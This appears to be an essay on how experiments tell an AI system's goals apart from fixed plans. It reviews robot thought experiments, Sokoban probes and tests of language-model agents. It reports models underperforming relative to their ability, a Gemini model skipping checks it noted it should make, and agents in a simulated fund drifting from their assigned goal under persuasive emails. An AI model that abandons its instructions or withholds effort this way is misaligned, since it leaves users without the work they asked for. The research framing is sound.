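To show that an inner state is a goal rather than a plan, an experimenter has to change it and see the system pursue a new outcome by routes that suit that outcome. If the experimenter moves the mark on the replanning robot's map from C3 to A3, the robot heads for A3 from any cell and goes round any block on the way. Changing the plan robot's commands to up, up, right, right alters only its route from A1, and the new route fails as easily as the old one.

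The alteration mustn't supply the routes itself. Someone could rewrite hundreds of entries in the robot with 2,304 of them so that it reached A3 by sensible detours, but that person would have worked out the detours. The mark on the map contains no information about routes, so the robot with the map must work them out.

By this standard, the Sokoban studies found plans, because the alterations that worked changed how the boxes reached their targets but not the outcome. The 2024 study came closer to altering a goal when it tried to change which target the network would fill next, but this worked in only 4.6 per cent of cases, or 13.2 per cent by the more generous count. Even success would have changed only the order in which the network filled the targets. The failures don't show that the network has no goal, because other parts of its activity may have contradicted the altered part.

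The goal may instead be in the learned connections that make chains of moves start from target squares. An experimenter could change these connections so that the chains started from another kind of square, then see whether the network pushed boxes there and found its way round new walls. If it did, the connections would be a good candidate for the network's goal.

Even if moving the mark on the replanning robot's map changes where it goes, the edit may have changed a belief rather than the robot's goal. If the robot goes to C3 only to charge, the mark records where it can charge, and moving the mark to A3 gives the robot a false belief but leaves its goal unchanged. The experimenter can test this by letting the robot reach A3 and discover that there is no charging point. If it stays there, reaching the marked square was probably its goal, but if it sets off to look for a charger elsewhere,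 its goal was charging. Any destination that a probe reads from a language-model agent may likewise reflect a belief rather than a goal.

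## What tests of language-model agents have found

A language-model agent is a language model connected to software that turns its text into actions, such as clicking on a web page or moving through a simulated building. Its goal usually comes from a written prompt, so a tester can change the goal by changing a sentence. It is less clear whether a goal that changes with the prompt counts as the agent's own.

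### Long tasks and wanting

In 2023 the AI researcher Nate Soares observed that the AI systems of the time were bad at long tasks, such as new kinds of engineering project or a series of novels full of foreshadowing, and that they didn't seem to want much. He argued that these two observations were really one. He used "want" in a behaviourist sense close to James's test, in which a system wants an outcome if it keeps turning back towards it whatever obstacle gets in the way. He thought it would be a contradiction, or at least extremely surprising, if systems became good at long tasks without wanting more in this sense.

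The argument rests on the world being large and unpredictable. A chess program can't list its moves in advance, because they depend on the opponent's replies and there are far too many possible games. A scientist can't decide in advance how to respond to every possible experimental result. Describing a reasoner that responds to whatever happens takes much less space than listing a response to every possibility. Jonsson and Backstrom's work on universal plans supports this part of the argument, but it doesn't show that a system that succeeds at long tasks cares how they turn out.

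Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, argued that a system may be good at working out which action would produce the most X without wanting X. If someone asks it about Y instead, it may apply the same skill to Y. Christiano also thought that systems were already getting better at long tasks, so their apparent lack of wants should count as evidence against Soares's view. He asked what task Soares thought they could not do without wanting things. Christiano didn't think foreshadowing was a good example, since a writer can decide the ending first and then add the hints.

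Another participant in the discussion imagined training an AI to carry out a six-month project by having a person rate its work every hour. The AI might finish the project while aiming only at the next good rating.

The participants also disagreed about goals that come from a prompt. One argued that a language model with a suitable prompt and supporting software wants things by Soares's definition, though less than a person does. Christiano replied that, if so, users can control what it wants by changing the prompt, whereas the usual arguments that AI is dangerous are about wants that people can't control or test for. The first participant answered that whether a system has a goal is a separate question from whether people can control it.

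That answer seems right for telling a goal from a fixed plan. A prompt works like the mark on the replanning robot's map, as long as the model finds its own way to the outcome in the prompt. But Christiano's point limits such a test, which can't show whether the model also has goals that no prompt gave it.

### Ability and effort

When an agent fails, it may not have been pursuing the outcome, or it may have been unable to reach it. Maximum entropy goal-directedness doesn't separate the two, because a clumsy agent scores lower than a skilful one. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure each model's ability first and then ask how much of it the model uses:

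goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result at full ability − random result).

A model that does the task as well as it can scores 1, even if the result is poor, and a model that does no better than chance scores 0.

In March and April 2025, researchers tested eight models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in a simulated world of blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but every reading had a random error of roughly a tenth of the block's height. The researchers separately tested how accurately each model could measure a single block, and simulated the towers it would build if it always measured that well.

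Two blocks picked at random from a set of five make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5. Suppose a model's measuring errors would limit its towers to an average of 17 centimetres even if it took full care, and its towers actually average 16.5. Its score is (16.5 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15) = 0.75.

Most of the models scored below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built without doing so. Its towers were not the best it could have built. It was able to take the extra measurements, so it fell short through lack of effort.

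Everitt and colleagues checked whether the models had lost track in a long conversation. When they gave the Gemini models the same steps one at a time, in conversations at least as long, the models generally did better than on the whole task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, the model performed well below its full ability.

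Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to give short answers and finish promptly. In that case, a model that stops measuring early may be giving up some accuracy for another goal. A low score therefore shows that the model pursued the goal in the prompt only weakly, but not whether it was pursuing something else. The results also exclude models that reason at length before answering, because those models often made up the simulator's replies.

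A high score doesn't rule out a fixed plan, since the plan robot would score 1 on the open grid. One of the block tasks is more informative. The model had to sort the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height and build them, while the simulator replaced 20 per cent of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted extracts from Wikipedia into its messages. Building two towers from five blocks takes six actions, so a fixed list of actions would run without a replacement only about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ = 0.26). Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very highly on this task, which is some evidence that they were correcting for the disturbances.

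Agents on real websites more often seem to fail because they lack an ability. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, March 2026) tested three small models (GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) on 104 tasks, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and saving it as the user's home store. GPT-5 nano's plans left out only 4.2 per cent of the steps in plans based on experts' annotations. The main difficulty was turning each step into the right clicks and typing, and it remained when the researchers supplied an accurate plan. Replanning once after a failed step substantially raised the success rate. Someone who counted only completed tasks could easily mistake an agent that can't work a drop-down menu for one that isn't pursuing the outcome.

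### New layouts and lost progress

Researchers can also run the oldest of the tests, changing the starting point, on a language model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (February 2026), researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. They used 300 grids, ranging from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells and from open floors to mazes, and ran the model ten times on each. They then reflected each grid, rotated it, flipped it along its diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal. All four changes keep the shortest route the same length, so they alter the correct moves without making the task harder.

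None of the changes to the grids made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance. A memorised series of moves would have failed on most of the altered grids. A simple rule such as "step towards the goal" would have worked on the altered grids, but not in the mazes. The mazes had no loops, so only one of the four moves was right in any cell, and guessing would have been right 25 per cent of the time. The model was right 66.6 per cent of the time in the mazes, compared with 100 per cent on open grids. The goal was the same in both, so the drop is better evidence of limited ability than of a missing goal.

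Everitt and colleagues tested persistence by asking models to build a tower of 15 blocks. They made the tower fall at a certain height, and the model could then rebuild it or give up. Models with higher goal-directedness scores generally rebuilt more, although the Gemini models didn't fit the pattern. A model that gave up after the fall had already shown that it could stack blocks, so it probably didn't stop for lack of ability. But rebuilding doesn't require much of a goal, since a program with the single rule "if the tower has fewer than 15 blocks, add one" would do it every time. Language models also sometimes get stuck repeating the same output, which could look like persistence.

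Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, published in October 2026, led agents off course while they were using a computer. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and three smaller open models on office software, browsers and other programs. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. Each trial had four stages:

1. The researchers took a run in which the model had succeeded, and kept it only if the same actions succeeded again in three replays.
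2. They replayed it up to some point in the middle, then had the model take one or more wrong steps, until the task was no longer complete.
3. They let the model act for up to ten steps.
4. They replayed the rest of the original actions, to see whether these still completed the task.

The last stage runs the original actions as a fixed plan. They will work only if the model has put the computer back as it was, including files and settings that don't show on the screen. The screen must also look the same.

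The models seldom restored the earlier state when left to carry on with the task. EvoCUA-32B, a model trained specially for computer use, did so less than 1 per cent of the time. When the researchers explicitly asked for the earlier state, the success rate rose by about 18 percentage points on average. The general-purpose models improved most, and the specially trained ones much less. Bang and colleagues suggest that training on successful runs, which only go forwards, may have weakened the specially trained models' ability to go back.

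The general-purpose models were therefore able to undo mistakes more often than they did. They may still have had the goal of completing the task, because completing it may not require going back. The replanning robot would fail this experiment's test, because it has no reason to return to a cell that someone pushed it from. A more direct test of persistence would be to let the models continue to the end from each wrong state and count the tasks they complete.

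Bang and colleagues did measure completed tasks in a different experiment, which added a recovery step to ordinary runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate rose from 70.3 to 71.8 per cent, and that of the small general-purpose model Qwen3.5-9B rose from 38.8 to 41.6. EvoCUA-32B's fell from 54.9 to 51.6. They did only two runs of each, and most of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

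Some of the mistakes after a poor recovery look like set behaviour. In one case, a terminal window covered the screen, but the agent scrolled down to look for a font as if the font menu were still open. It continued from the point it should have reached, much as the plan robot does after someone lifts it back a cell. However, a false belief about the screen would produce the same action, and the agent would presumably have acted differently if it had registered the terminal.

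### Distractions and drift

An agent can also make wrong moves because it is drawn to an object it doesn't need. The grid-world researchers added a key and a locked door to some of their grids. When the door blocked the way to the goal, GPT-OSS-20B fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. They then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the key in 17 per cent, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key.

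The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in computer games, and that this association sometimes overrode the prompt. That would make the key a cue for a habit. The behaviour might instead reflect a second goal, or a sensible precaution in case the key was useful. The devaluation experiment that Schulz and Scheuber proposed could help to distinguish these explanations, because the experimenters would control what the agent had learned about the object before making it worthless. The model usually ignored the key, so it was able to do so whichever explanation is right.

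Agents can also depart from a goal gradually, which is called drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models manage a simulated investment fund. The prompt told the model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. They mainly measured drift as the drop in the share of the budget invested in stocks that suit the goal. If a model puts 80 per cent into such stocks when left alone and 60 per cent under pressure, its drift is 0.2.

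The pressure came from news reports and from emails in which clients and colleagues argued for the opposite goal but never ordered the model to change. Over 30 rounds of trading, models told to maximise profits drifted by 0.51 to 0.93, and those told to minimise emissions by 0.25 to 0.37. Telling the model that its assigned goal was its "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift. In the pressure messages, appeals to helpfulness worked better than blunt demands.

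The models changed what they bought in response to what they read, so this part of the experiment doesn't support the fixed-plan interpretation. It also doesn't show that they had no goal, since a human fund manager who heard repeatedly from unhappy clients might reasonably conclude that the original instruction was only part of the job. The models had evidently been able to follow the instruction, so the change was in how much weight they gave it.

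In the harder version, the prompt told the model to make money first, until the fund reached a certain size, and then return to cutting emissions. To follow it, the model had to notice that the first phase was over, buy different stocks and sell the old ones. All four models did worse as the first phase got longer, but the differences between them were large:

- GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds.
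- Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly bought the right stocks after the switch, but increasingly failed to sell the wrong ones.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in what it bought, in 240 runs, even after 64 rounds and more than 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In the hardest runs it was slightly slow to sell.

A model that keeps buying profitable but polluting stocks after the switch resembles one of Adams's rats after long training. Arike and colleagues found some evidence for this comparison. When they replaced the first phase with a single message of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so the distance from the original instruction wasn't the main cause. When they replaced the model's earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of strings. The models seemed to be copying the pattern of their own past replies. But a model that copies random strings can't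 trade at all, and the scoring counts this as drift, so the second result is clearer evidence of a loss of function than of a habit.

A model could also fail this test through lack of ability, because it had to use a tool to check the size of the fund to know when to switch. Arike and colleagues also asked the models at the end what goal they were following. In runs that combined the switch with pressure from emails, GPT-4o mini usually named a goal that conflicted with the original one, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. This suggests that GPT-4o mini had lost the original goal and not just failed to carry it out, unless it inferred its answer from its recent trades. Because Claude 3.5 Sonnet already did so well, Arike and colleagues advise against using these tests to compare later models.

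### Plans that agents announce

Many agents write out a plan before they act. If the plan controlled their actions, those actions would be easy to predict from it. In Huang and colleagues' study of commitment, software carried out the plans, whereas in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, September 2026), the model chose each action with the plan available to it. A program then checked whether the actions covered every step of the plan in order, allowing for extra actions in between.

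The table shows how often three models kept to the plan and how often they completed the task.

| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: kept plan / completed task | Qwen3.6-35B: kept plan / completed task | Gemma-4-26B: kept plan / completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated housework (ALFWorld) | 27.4% / 48.0% | 23.7% / 54.0% | 21.5% / 15.3% |
| Recorded web tasks (Mind2Web) | 44.6% / 3.8% | 36.1% / 3.6% | 28.2% / 4.3% |
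| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 25.4% / 36.0% | 23.5% / 22.3% | 12.1% / 12.6% |
| Simulated websites (WebArena) | 67.9% / 47.2% | 42.2% / 33.8% | 61.4% / 30.4% |

The abstract's range of 22 to 45 per cent for keeping to the plan on the first three sets of tasks leaves out Gemma's 12.1 per cent on software repairs. All these rates are uncertain, because the checking program's verdicts often differed from people's. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement with two human judges was 0.31 and 0.34. The judges' agreement with each other was only slightly higher, at 0.35, so it may be hard to tell whether an agent has followed a plan.

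The housework results are the most useful for telling a goal from a plan. DeepSeek completed 48 per cent of the tasks but kept to its plan in only 27.4 per cent of runs. If both figures cover the same runs, DeepSeek completed the task without keeping to its plan in at least 20 per cent of them, and Qwen did so in at least 30 per cent. In these runs the models reached the outcome without following the plan they had announced, as one would expect of an agent with a goal. On the web tasks, DeepSeek often kept to its plan but almost never completed the task.

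However, departing from a plan isn't always intelligent replanning. Oota and colleagues also used software that made the models follow a complete plan without revising it. On the housework tasks, this raised DeepSeek's success rate from 48 per cent, when it was free to leave the plan, to 56 per cent, and Gemma's from 15 to 52. Making the models reconsider the plan after each step raised the rates further, to 63 and 55 per cent. The models also strayed more from longer plans. They kept to between 37 and 50 per cent of housework plans with four or five steps, but to at most 21 per cent of those with six or seven. They seem to have had difficulty keeping track of a plan, which is a lack of ability and only weak evidence about whether they had the goal.

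### Maps and plans inside the model

The grid-world researchers also looked for the goal in GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict from that activity what each cell of the grid contained. On 11 × 11 grids it was right about 75.7 per cent of the time, compared with 39.1 per cent for a simpler linear probe. The neural-network probe located the goal only approximately, but its best guess was on average less than two steps away, even on the largest grids.

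The researchers then checked whether the model's wrong moves were right on the decoded grid, which represents the map the model seemed to be using. About 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. This supports the view that many failures came from a poor map and not from a missing goal. The support is limited, though, because the model's moves fitted the decoded grid slightly less well overall. On average, 82.5 per cent were right on the decoded grid and about 87 per cent on the real one. The researchers think this is because they reduced each blurred position to a single cell. The support is also limited because some wrong moves would be right by chance on any slightly different map.

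Another probe was used to predict the model's upcoming moves. Before the model had reasoned in words, the probe correctly predicted the next move 41.5 per cent of the time and the next five in order 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent and 0.1 per cent for guessing. After the reasoning, its accuracy rose to 66.5 per cent for the next move but fell for runs of five or more. Accuracy in reading the map also fell, from about 75 to 60 per cent. The model therefore seems to start with a rough plan and then concentrate on the next step.

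The grid-world researchers tested whether the model used this information by replacing some of its internal activity with activity from a version of the grid where the agent or the goal was in another place. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it answers. Replacing every layer where the model reads the grid is much like giving it a different grid, so the result doesn't identify any particular internal state as the goal.

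Decoding the goal square's position with a probe wouldn't show that the model is pursuing the square, because a model told to avoid it would need the same information. Researchers could give the model that instruction and compare the two cases. The square's position should be equally easy to decode in both, and whatever differs between them would be a better candidate for the goal.
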